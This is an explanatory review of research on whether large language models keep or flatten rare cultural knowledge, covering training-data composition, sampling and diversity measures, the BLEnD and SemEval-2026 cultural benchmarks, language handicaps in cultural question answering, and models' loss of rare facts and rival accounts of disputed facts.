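# Do Language Models Preserve or Flatten the Long Tail of Human Culture?

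## What it means for a model to keep or lose rare parts of a culture

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous collection of human writing. A few languages, places and works appear in that collection constantly, but most appear rarely. Whether a model keeps or loses the rare material is an open question. A model might also keep it but never include it in its answers, and might in time change how much of it people write down.

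Nettlemas, a custom that has died out, is an example of the rare parts of a culture that a model might keep or lose. On the last night of April, boys in Cork, in the south of Ireland, used to walk the streets with bunches of nettles and sting one another. A description of Ireland from 1841 mentions it, as do a few later works, and Devon, Cornwall and parts of Scotland had similar customs. Someone who asks an assistant how the Irish used to mark the start of May might hear about the nettles, or might hear only about better-known customs, however often they ask.

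Items like this make up the long tail of a culture. Each one appears rarely in a body of text, but together they account for much of it. The few items that appear very often are the head. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that web text has roughly this shape, with a small fraction of facts appearing very often and most hardly at all. They include minor languages and dialects, local customs, specialist knowledge, and history with little online presence in the long tail. Flattening, which many papers call homogenization, is a fall in the share or number of rare items between a source and what someone makes from it.

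### How a model is built and used

A developer first assembles a corpus, the text from which the model will learn. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus, and software adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the right token more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then makes it a good assistant, largely by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly.

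Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish a copy from every training stage, was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. Post-training for one version then used about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, about 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and about 105,000 prompts for a final round of reinforcement learning. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but it determines most of how the model behaves in conversation.

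To produce each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling rule picks one. A temperature setting below 1 makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones less likely, without ruling any out. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90%, and discards the rest. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia text through five open models to see how often sampling rules would have excluded the writer's own next token. Top-p at 90% excluded it about 8% of the time, and a cruder rule that keeps only the ten most likely tokens excluded it about 18% of the time.

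Many assistants also use retrieval, in which a search engine finds documents and the model answers from them as well as from what it learned in training. Retrieval can let a model describe a custom it never learned, but only if someone has written about the custom online and the search finds it.

### Five places where rare material can disappear

Nettlemas may never enter a model's training data. People in Cork probably never wrote down most of what they knew about the night, and developers filter what was written. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) treats these gaps in the archive as the initial cause of lost diversity, before any model exists.

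A rare passage may enter the corpus without the model storing it. A passage that occurs only a few times produces a few small adjustments to the parameters, and adjustments for more common material can then overwrite them, as Badhe and colleagues explain. It is not obvious how much large current models lose this way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving models the text that leads up to each fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of them. But developers tend to favor Wikipedia when they build a corpus, so the result is limited evidence about whether models store something like a stray paragraph from 1841.

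A model may store a custom without producing it in an answer. When the models that Calderon and colleagues tested had to answer without intermediate reasoning, they failed on ordinary questions about 25–33% of the same facts, mostly obscure ones. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) gives an example from Japan, where pumpkins are mostly green. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Naming the culture elicits the knowledge, but the stories that models wrote under such prompts were more alike and more stereotyped.

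A model's weak command of a language can also hide knowledge it has stored. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared English and local-language questions across 13 locales and about 80 models, using questions with no cultural content to measure general skill in each language. Once the comparison was adjusted for that skill, models accessed local knowledge better in the local language in nearly all settings, even where raw scores were higher in English.

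The remaining losses happen outside the model. People may stop writing about Nettlemas if the assistants they consult for a school essay or a tourist leaflet never mention it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of the evidence, describes a loop of this kind, in which users absorb a model's common patterns and repeat them in their own writing. The next training corpus may then lack the custom, because developers build the corpus from what people and models have written in the meantime. Repeated training on model output makes rare items vanish first, a process known as model collapse. A less complete record would also mislead anyone trying to infer from it what people value.

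A model can preserve rare parts of a culture at one of these places and flatten them at another. GPT-4o kept the green pumpkin in its parameters but left it out of its default answer. An assistant with a good search tool could report on Nettlemas even if it had stored nothing about it. So two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions and both be right, if one tests what the model has stored and the other counts what it includes in its default answers.

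### What the training data holds

The companies behind the best-known models publish little about their training data, so the evidence comes from public datasets and from inference. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets for cultural content, subject and place. In CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web pages for pretraining, 65% of the samples had some cultural content. The share was 12% in a set of instructions for fine-tuning, 18% in a set for preference training, and 0.8% in a set of reasoning problems.

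The drop is probably real, but its size depends partly on the method. The team labeled whole documents from CulturaX but only the users' prompts from the post-training sets, and a long document is more likely to mention a festival or a dish. They also took 10,000 documents from each language other than English and 100,000 from English, so the 65% describes a sample far more evenly spread across languages than the web is. Leaving code out of the instruction set made the drop look smaller, since that set's share would be lower than 12% with code included. Human annotators agreed only modestly on which samples were cultural.

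Much of the decline comes from the mix of subjects. Mathematics supplies about 42% of the labeled instruction prompts, and only 3% of those have cultural content. But the cultural share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, 88% of samples were cultural in CulturaX, compared with 49% in the instruction set and 36% in the preference set. Instruction data need not lose this much cultural content. In the Aya Dataset, a much smaller instruction set whose prompts came from a multilingual community of volunteers, 68% of samples were cultural.

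Sahu and colleagues also found a long tail of places within each language. Among the Spanish samples in CulturaX with cultural content and an identifiable place, 32% concerned Spain, 13% Mexico and 4% Chile. In Amharic, 73% concerned Ethiopia and 2% Eritrea. The five leading countries in English were the United States, India, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, with Ireland ranking lower. Adding languages to a dataset brought in more places but soon stopped raising the share of cultural content.

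The corpora that companies use may be even more unevenly divided between languages, according to an indirect estimate by Takase and Honda (2026) in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They had base models generate 100,000 texts each without a prompt and counted the languages, assuming that the output mirrors the training mix. They estimated English's share at 92% for Llama 3.1, 75% for Gemma 3 and 73% for Qwen 3, compared with 43% in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many corpora draw on. Russian makes up about 10% of Common Crawl, but its estimated share was around 1% or less for all three models. For Llama 2, whose makers published a breakdown, the method got the ranking of languages roughly right, which is weaker support than getting the percentages right.

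Greater overall scale does not seem to make up for too little training on text in a culture's own language. Takase and Honda found that scores on Japanese cultural questions rose with the amount of computation used to train on Japanese text specifically. On one quiz set, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters scored 52, while a Qwen model about ten times its size scored 35.

Narrow post-training data can also make a model's answers less varied on every topic, not only cultural ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each prompt from Olmo 3 at every stage of training. The base model's 16 answers contained about 3.4 distinct meanings, and the finished models' about 1.8. The version trained on answers from two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety in that one step. A version trained on a wider mix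 of sources had lost only 38% at the same point, but after the later stages it had lost 66%, compared with 62% for the version with two teachers. This drop in variety does not necessarily make anyone worse off. Some of the lost answers were errors, and on creative writing a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Measuring variety

Counting distinct items is the simplest measure of variety, but it treats an item that appears once the same as one that appears in half of all texts. Effective diversity weighs items by how common they are. If p is the share of each item, then

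D = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where the sum runs over all the items. The part inside the brackets is the entropy of the mix, and the exponential turns it back into a number of items. Ecologists developed the measure, under the name Hill-Shannon diversity, to compare populations of species, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, who used it to compare 27 models with web search, give the plain reading: a mix with D = 4 is as varied as four equally common items, and half as varied as a mix with D = 8.

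An invented region has five versions of a wedding custom, whose shares in the corpus are 50, 26, 15, 6 and 3%. The formula gives an effective diversity of about 3.5. Suppose a model has learned these shares perfectly and each answer names one version. (This is a simplification, because real sampling works token by token.) A temperature of 0.5 squares every share and rescales the results to total 100%. Top-p at 90%, applied to the original shares, keeps the most common versions until their total passes 90%, so it keeps the first three.

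| Version | Corpus | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 72.5% | 54.9% |
| B | 26% | 19.6% | 28.6% |
| C | 15% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| D | 6% | 1.0% | 0 |
| E | 3% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Effective diversity | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The lower temperature scores worse than top-p on this measure, but it keeps all five versions, the rarest in about one answer in 380, while top-p eliminates two. The better setting therefore depends on whether the goal is to preserve the general spread of answers or version E in particular. A single diversity figure doesn't show which versions have disappeared, so a study of rare material also needs to report which items reached zero.

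### Compared with what?

An effective diversity of 2.2 is low only relative to some baseline. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the training corpus, defining narrowing as a shift from human-written training data to model output on a given task. Outsiders can rarely see the corpus, so some researchers use the base model instead. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) does this for answers about climate change. It argues that the choice is conservative because the base model is already a compression of the corpus, which is itself a filtered version of what people know, so the true narrowing is likely to be larger than the measured one. Base models also produce a lot of irrelevant text that can be mistaken for variety, so the study compares only the climate-related terms in each answer.

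Another possible baseline is the variety among living people's work. People repeat each other too, and Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, argue that only sameness beyond the ordinary human amount should count against a model. They divide the average dissimilarity between a model's outputs by the average dissimilarity between outputs from unaided people on the same task, so a ratio of 1 means the two sets are equally varied. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored below 1 on short stories, advertising slogans and new uses for household objects.

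The last candidate is whatever people would otherwise use, which for most factual questions is a search engine. Wright and colleagues used the top pages from a Google search as their baseline.

Whether a model seems to keep or lose diversity can depend on which of these it is compared with. Suppose that couples in the invented region practice all five versions equally, for an effective diversity of 5, and that a web search returns version A 80% of the time and version B the rest, for about 1.6. The model at temperature 0.5, with its 2.2, is then much less diverse than the population, somewhat less diverse than the corpus, and clearly more diverse than search. A comparison with living practice can also miss a loss. Nobody practices Nettlemas now, so a model that never mentioned it would show no loss against living practice, but would show one against the corpus.

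Results from real data can be just as sensitive to an analyst's choices. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed multiple-choice results behind earlier findings that different models agree suspiciously often. After accounting for some questions being easier than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. The paper studies agreement between models, not the survival of rare items, but the same sensitivity applies to both.

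The fair baseline depends on the claim. The training corpus is the right baseline for claims about what training and sampling do to the source material. If the claim is that a model represents a group of people badly, the right comparison is with those people, whatever the corpus contained. Knowledge collapse is the worry that a society will come to know less because it gets its information through models, so the baseline there is the source people are giving up in favor of models.

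## Everyday customs in 33 language and country pairs

The most direct way to compare a model with living people is to ask both the same questions. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this for daily life in 16 countries and regions, asking about topics such as birthday food and school sports. Almost everyone in a place knows the answers, but the web pages used for training seldom mention them, especially for places with little presence online. BLEnD therefore covers one part of the long tail, the customs that are common where people practice them but rare in training text, such as eating an ordinary Ethiopian breakfast.

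*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 33 pairs of a language and a place, such as Irish in Ireland or Tamil in Sri Lanka, and used it for a competition within SemEval, an annual series of tests for language software. Sixty-two teams submitted final results.

### Building the benchmark

At least two native speakers from each of the original places wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects: food, sports, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. They were told to avoid stereotypes and purely factual questions. The organizers removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country, which left 500 templates. One is "When do people from [region X] typically have dinner?", to be answered with a time on the 24-hour clock.

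Native speakers translated the templates and filled in the name of the place. Five local people then answered every question, with up to three short answers each and no help from a search engine or language model. They had all spent at least half their lives there, except in the case of North Korea, for which few people were available. Reviewers merged variants such as "apple" and "apples", listed synonyms, removed answers that didn't address the question, and translated the answers into English. A model can therefore answer questions about Ireland in Irish or in English, and the organizers can mark both versions against the same five people's answers.

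Software strips accents, reduces inflected words to a base form, and counts a model's answer as correct if it then exactly matches one of the collected answers. The organizers considered a looser comparison by meaning but decided against it, because two answers can be close in meaning and still describe different habits, such as having a croissant for breakfast and having cake or bread.

### Scores by place and language

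As a baseline, the organizers tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with simple instructions and no search. It averaged 59.5% on the newly added places. It scored highest for Singapore in English (85.2%) and lowest for Morocco in Arabic (31.2%). The table gives its scores for some of the places that had questions in both a local language and English.

| Place | Local language | Score in that language | Score in English |
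|---|---|---|---|
| France | French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan | Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Ecuador | Spanish | 53.2% | 61.2% |
| Basque Country | Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |

Of the 13 places tested in both English and a local language, GPT-4.1 did better in the local language in eight and in English in five. Chance alone can move a score on a 500-question set by about four points, so a few of the eight differences could be due to chance, but the 19-point gap for Ireland is too large for that.

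A model can handle a language well and still do poorly on questions about some of the people who speak it. GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% on Tamil questions about Singapore and 38.6% on Tamil questions about Sri Lanka. In Arabic, the score for Morocco was 33 points lower than the score for Egypt. Dialect may explain some of this gap, since Moroccans who answered in their own variety of Arabic would use words that a model writing standard Arabic would not. But Morocco also has the lowest English score of any new place, so dialect can't explain the whole gap. In 2024, Myung and colleagues also found that GPT-4, tested in Korean, scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. Many of its wrong answers about the North described life in the South.

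The 2024 results were much more uneven. The 16 models averaged 79% on questions about American culture in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic. GPT-4.1 scores 80% and 35% on those questions, but part of the improvement comes from comparing one strong model with an average that includes weak ones. Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4 is fairer. GPT-4's best and worst places were 57 points apart, while GPT-4.1 has a 48-point gap between the United States in English and northern Nigeria in Hausa.

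Even that comparison may overstate the newer model's ability, because anyone could download BLEnD's answers from 2024 onward. The competition's top-ranked system for short answers, which combined GPT-5.2 with retrieval, scored between 94% and 100% on each of the original places but averaged only 59.5% on the new ones. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on the published benchmark. The documents that the top-ranked system searched might also have contained the answers. Either way, the results on the new places are more reliable, and on those a newer model with a search tool only tied with plain GPT-4.1.

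The overall scores tied, but results on individual pairs differed widely. GPT-5.2 with retrieval was ahead by 17 points on Ecuador in Spanish, 10 on Basque and 8 on Irish, and behind by 14 on Tamil in Singapore and 6 on French. Another team found that retrieval improved answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes made answers about Britain and the United States worse. Search seems to help when the model has little stored information, but it can worsen answers that would already have been good.

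### What five people and exact matching can show

Exact matching marks some good answers as wrong. When one team had people check its system's answers in Persian, whose words take many forms, the human score was 18 percentage points higher than the automatic one. Exact matching may therefore substantially lower scores in inflected languages.

Local people also disagree with one another. In the original sets, an average of 3.2 of the five people gave the most popular answer to a question. A sixth resident would miss some answers too, so the highest achievable score is below 100%, and a model that scores 60% may be closer to a local person than it looks.

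Asking five people is enough to find what is typical in a place but not what is rare there. If one resident in ten follows a custom, and each person names only their own habit, the chance that it turns up among five people is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so a model that named the custom would be marked wrong more often than not. A model that always gave the most common answer in the country would do very well. One of the leading teams in the competition's multiple-choice track prompted its model to prefer widely practiced behavior, to choose the national norm where regions differ, and to favor the present day over historical or ceremonial customs. These instructions suit the test, but each of them would rule out Nettlemas. A model could get a perfect score on BLEnD even if it had lost every regional and extinct custom in the countries the benchmark covers.

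The benchmark does detect one kind of flattening within a country, in which models answer questions about ordinary life with the country's best-known emblems. Myung and colleagues had people sort a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers by type. The model often answered questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, one of the region's most famous dishes, whatever the question was. Reviewers judged 48% of the sampled Ethiopian answers to be stereotypes, mostly about food and festivals. Across all the models, scores were also lower for questions about food and holidays than for those about work and education.

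Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, argue that the design of the questions itself invites clichés. A question about what people in Greece do on New Year's Day calls for a generalization, and different Greeks will generalize differently. Moving a template from one country to another can also produce nonsense, such as a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China. (The benchmark lets people answer that a question does not apply to their culture, which limits the damage.)

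Their most serious objection is that every question names the country, which real users rarely do. Someone in Galway who wants ideas for a school lunch will not add "in Ireland", so the model may assume a different country. Veselovsky and colleagues found that leaving out the country lowered accuracy by more than 10% in most of the models they tested.

*The Culture Within* (2026) examined the same effect inside three open models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The researchers recorded each model's internal state just before it answered, with and without a country named, for 75 countries. With no country named, the models behaved as if the question were about the United States. The more a country's name changed the internal state, the more it tended to improve the answers, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across the models. BLEnD's scores are therefore probably an upper estimate of how much local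 custom appears in answers when people don't name a country.

### Missing knowledge or weak language

GPT-4.1's low score in Irish could mean that the model has stored little about Irish life, or that it has stored a fair amount but handles the Irish language badly. Its score of 60% in English suggests that language is part of the problem, since the questions and the five people's answers are the same. The multiple-choice track, in which the model picks one of four answers in English, also suggests this, because GPT-4.1 got 91% of the Irish questions right. Multiple choice is much easier, because guessing gives 25%, the wrong options come from other countries, and the organizers left out questions with no typical answer. Still, a model that had stored nothing about Irish habits could not reach 91%.

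One team's system answered in English and then translated the answer. It scored 49% in Irish, compared with 41% for GPT-4.1, even though it scored 8 points lower than GPT-4.1 on Ireland in English.

These comparisons can show that a model does worse in Irish, but not how much of the shortfall comes from general weakness in the language. *The Masked Advantage*, the study of 13 locales described earlier, can separate that weakness from gaps in cultural knowledge because it includes culture-neutral questions. The researchers took 2,058 of these for each language from Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of exam-style questions. They also collected culture-specific questions from regional sources, including 785 for Greek, and native speakers kept only those that required local knowledge. Each of the 79 models answered both kinds of question in the local language and in English.

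The two sets are not equally hard, so raw percentages from them can't be subtracted from one another. The researchers instead used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on one scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of a question and θ is the model's ability. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Each model gets four values of θ, one for each combination of question type and language.

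Subtracting a model's ability in English from its ability in the local language on the neutral questions gives its general handicap in that language. The same subtraction on the culture-specific questions gives that handicap combined with any benefit from asking about a culture in its own language. Subtracting the first difference from the second removes the handicap and leaves the benefit.

Greek is a good example because its raw result suggests the wrong conclusion. The study compares Greek-adapted models with the average of general-purpose ones, and the general models' figures can be calculated from that comparison. Krikri-8B is a version of Llama that a Greek team trained further on Greek text. Each percentage in the table is the chance that a model would answer a question correctly in Greek if it had a 50% chance of correctly answering an equally hard question of the same type in English.

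| | Neutral questions | Greek cultural questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | −0.77 (32%) | −0.26 (44%) | +0.51 |
| Krikri-8B | −0.44 (39%) | +0.39 (60%) | +0.83 |

When asked in Greek instead of English, the general models fall from 50% to 44% on cultural questions. If Greek were only a handicap, they would fall to 32%, as they do on neutral questions, so something about asking in Greek offsets most of the loss. Someone looking only at the raw scores would still conclude that English is the better language for questions about Greece. Krikri, which has a smaller handicap in Greek, scores higher on these questions in Greek than in English.

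The same pattern holds almost everywhere. On neutral questions, the general models did worse in the local language in all 13 cases, even in French and Chinese, with an average gap of −0.79. Yet the final difference favored the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language. The language handicap shrank as the amount of available text grew, from −1.22 for Telugu and Nepali to −0.54 for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French. The cultural benefit had no clear relation to the amount of text, but it was larger when a model's developers came from the region. On Chinese questions, it was 1.44 for Chinese models and 0.74 for the others. The equivalent figures for Arabic and French are based on only two and three models, respectively.

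Better models seem to need less correction. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have some of the smallest language handicaps in the study, and they answered most of the cultural questions better in the local language without any adjustment. GPT-4.1's results on France and Japan look similar. Its results on Ireland and the Basque Country look like the Greek case, but the study doesn't include Irish or Basque, and BLEnD lacks the neutral questions needed for the same calculation.

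The design does not exclude another explanation for the 98%. The neutral questions were written in English and translated into the other languages, whereas the cultural questions were written in the local language and translated into English by Claude Sonnet 4. Every question may be a little easier in its original language, either because translation blurs the wording or because the original was in the training data. If so, the calculation would show a benefit for the local language even if models stored cultural knowledge independently of language. Native speakers checked the English translations, and the researchers dropped the flawed ones, which addresses blurred wording but not exposure to the originals. The 98% is therefore weaker evidence of a link between cultural knowledge and language than it seems. The larger benefit for Chinese models on Chinese questions is harder to explain this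 way, unless those models had seen more Chinese exams.

The questions are also far from daily life. Many come from exams, all are multiple choice, and some of the sets are small, with 73 cultural questions for Japanese and 75 for Polish. Results from open-ended writing are less favorable to local languages. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, prompted models to produce chains of cultural knowledge about five countries and had people judge them for relevance, correctness and coherence. The English versions were better, even for Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic cultures. The two findings are compatible because Tonga and colleagues measured the overall result, with the language handicap included. The overall result matters to users because someone who asks in Indonesian gets limited help from knowledge that a model can express well only in English.

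Given the two studies, a low BLEnD score is hard to treat as proof that a model has lost cultural knowledge. Some of the knowledge that seems missing is stored in the model, and better training in the language could bring it out without new material about the culture. It is unclear how much is stored. But the score of 43% for Morocco in English, where language skill is not the obstacle, suggests that some of the knowledge is absent, or at least much harder to elicit.

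### Cuisines without neighbors

A model could do well on BLEnD by storing a separate list of facts for every country. A person who knows about food also knows that neighboring cuisines share ingredients and methods, and so can make a reasonable guess about a place they have never visited. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), a position paper, argued that researchers should test for this awareness of how cultures vary as well as for facts. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a way to do so and covers eight models, 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency.

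*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes the method. In each domain, the researchers asked a model the same question about all 170 countries and recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer. They then calculated how similar the answers were for each pair of countries. The resulting 170-by-170 grid of similarities shows which countries the model treats as alike.

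Two numbers summarize the map, a grid that can be split into independent patterns, each with a strength called an eigenvalue. Effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns. Its formula is usually the same as the one for effective diversity, with the strengths of patterns in place of the shares of customs. The spectral gap ratio measures how much countries agree, and it is high when one shared pattern is much stronger than the next strongest.

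The table uses four invented countries to illustrate the numbers. Its gap ratio is the largest eigenvalue divided by the second largest, which is the simplest definition.

| Similarity among the four countries | Real domain it resembles | Effective rank | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four identical | House numbers | 1.0 | No upper limit |
| Two identical pairs with nothing in common | Religion | 2.0 | 1.0 |
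| Every pair 40% similar | Food | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| No similarity at all | Currency | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Food and currency both have many patterns, so effective rank alone hardly separates them. The gap ratio separates them because cuisines overlap, while currencies mostly don't. All eight models put food in the same category as currency, with high variety and no shared structure. The researchers conclude that the models have learned national dishes as separate, stereotyped labels. A possible reason comes from Cohere (2026), a company that builds multilingual models, which found that most of the cultural content left in later training data concerns facts and named things such as foods and holidays. That content would teach a model the labels but little about norms or preferences.

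The finding fits GPT-4's tendency to answer *seblak* to any question about West Javanese food, but little human evidence supports it. The researchers asked 80 people, five from each of 16 world regions, to rank the nine domains by how much they would expect answers to vary between countries. These people also put national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end. Their rankings show how varied they think food is, not whether they think cuisines form clusters. The claim that the models are wrong about clusters seems to rest mainly on the researchers' own expectations about food. The method may also miss some real overlap by treating *polo* for Iran and *plov* for Uzbekistan as unrelated answers, although both are rice pilafs.

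Larger models did not do consistently better. Llama with 8 billion parameters did better than Llama with 70 billion, and two sizes of Gemma scored about the same. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, treated all countries as alike in every domain. But the study tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and every question was in English, so it doesn't show whether the large commercial models that most people use have the same problem with food.

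A second experiment tested whether the measure matters in practice. GPT-4o simulated users with the breakfast habits of ten real volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to them across 1,200 conversations. An automated judge scored how well the final recipe suited the person and how much the model had tried to find out about them first. The Llama models, which had done well on the map of countries, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Gemma did worse despite strong results on ordinary tests of facts. Seven of the volunteers then rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them, and their rankings agreed with the judge's. However, they found the recipes repetitive and shallow, mostly clichés or small variations on a single dish.

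## Rare facts and competing accounts of them

BLEnD covers customs that almost everyone in a place knows, even in countries where models score badly. Much of the long tail consists of more obscure material, such as the founding year of a small museum or a version of events that only a few sources give. Researchers mostly study this material through facts, because a date is easier to check against a source than a custom is.

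### Why models miss rare facts

In an early and influential study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each one. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

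People who answered similar questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for some of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on those that originally had many documents, which suggests that having more relevant documents improves accuracy. Adding another web corpus would probably not help much, because the same facts were rare in the corpora they compared.

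Rare facts leave only a weak trace in a model's parameters, and better-known facts interfere with them. For example, a model trained on thousands of sentences about the founder of a large bank may give that founder's name when asked who founded a small bank with a similar name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites evidence that popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge in this way.

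Larger models learn more rare facts. Extrapolating from BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to be accurate on rare facts. That estimate now looks too high, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from rarely viewed pages, compared with 99.5% from popular ones. Companies don't publish the sizes of such models, but Li's rough estimate for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

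Li tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. On the most obscure tier, which includes questions about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, even the best models scored 22–28%. Li set the boundary of that tier just beyond what Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer, so the low scores partly result from that choice.

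Newer models did not recall detectably more rare facts than older models of the same size. On exam-style tests, by contrast, a small model from 2026 can match a model from 2023 that is ten times larger. Switching to small, cheap models could therefore lose part of the long tail without lowering the scores that developers usually report.

### What models leave out

A trivia question tests a model only on a fact that a researcher thought to ask about. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead prompted models to list every fact they could about a subject, then compared each list with statements from the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Recall is the share of these reference statements that the list covers, and precision is the share of the list's statements that the reference texts support. If a model makes four statements about a village and the texts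 support three, its precision is 75% no matter how much it leaves out.

In June 2026, they compared 200 subjects at each of three levels of popularity. They measured popularity by the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

| Statements in Wikidata | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 24.2% | 75.7% | 26.4% | 51.2% |
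| 20–49 | 28.5% | 74.5% | 27.7% | 51.0% |
| 50 or more | 38.7% | 79.2% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-5.4 leaves out more about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, but what it includes is almost as reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 leaves out more about obscure subjects and also makes more unsupported statements about them. Llama 4 Scout had a recall below 10% at every level.

Part of GPT-5.4's drop may come from the prompt, which told models to expect 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects but perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. When the researchers varied these numbers in another experiment, GPT-5.4's recall rose at first and then leveled off, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Even the least popular subjects had Wikipedia articles of at least 2,000 characters, so recall could be much lower for something more obscure, like Nettlemas.

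This method handles disputed facts badly. When the reference texts contradicted each other, the judge model had to treat a statement as unsupported, so the tested model lost precision whichever account it gave.

### Losing every account but one

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recover both accounts of a disputed fact from memory. They started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from a training corpus, and used a language model to find pages that disagreed about the same detail. Another model turned the disagreements into questions. The team kept a question only if a search agent found independent support for both answers and human reviewers approved it. This left 1,094 questions about 402 disagreements.

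One question concerns the cause of death that Pakistani officials first announced after former prime minister Benazir Bhutto was assassinated. Some reports give a skull fracture and others a gunshot wound to the neck, but none of the 32 models gave both.

The models had no search tool and were instructed to state every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed. The table shows how often some of the models gave both accounts, only one, or neither. The last column also includes answers that contained a wrong account.

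| Model | Both accounts | One account | Neither, or a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Larger models do better here, although they tend to make less varied claims when they write about a topic at length. But the larger Qwen model improved on the smaller one mostly in its ability to give a single account.

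An ordinary test with one accepted answer could miss this loss. Kimi K3 gave at least one supported account, and no wrong one, on 97.6% of the questions. When a model has lost a fact altogether, the user may get an "I don't know" or an error they can catch, but when it has lost only the rival account, they get a well-supported answer with no sign that anyone disagrees. This is a distinct kind of flattening because the model still covers the subject but leaves out the disagreement about it. If sources split 80 to 20 between two accounts, their effective diversity is about 1.65. A model that always gives the majority account reduces that to 1, even though each of its answers would pass a fact-check.

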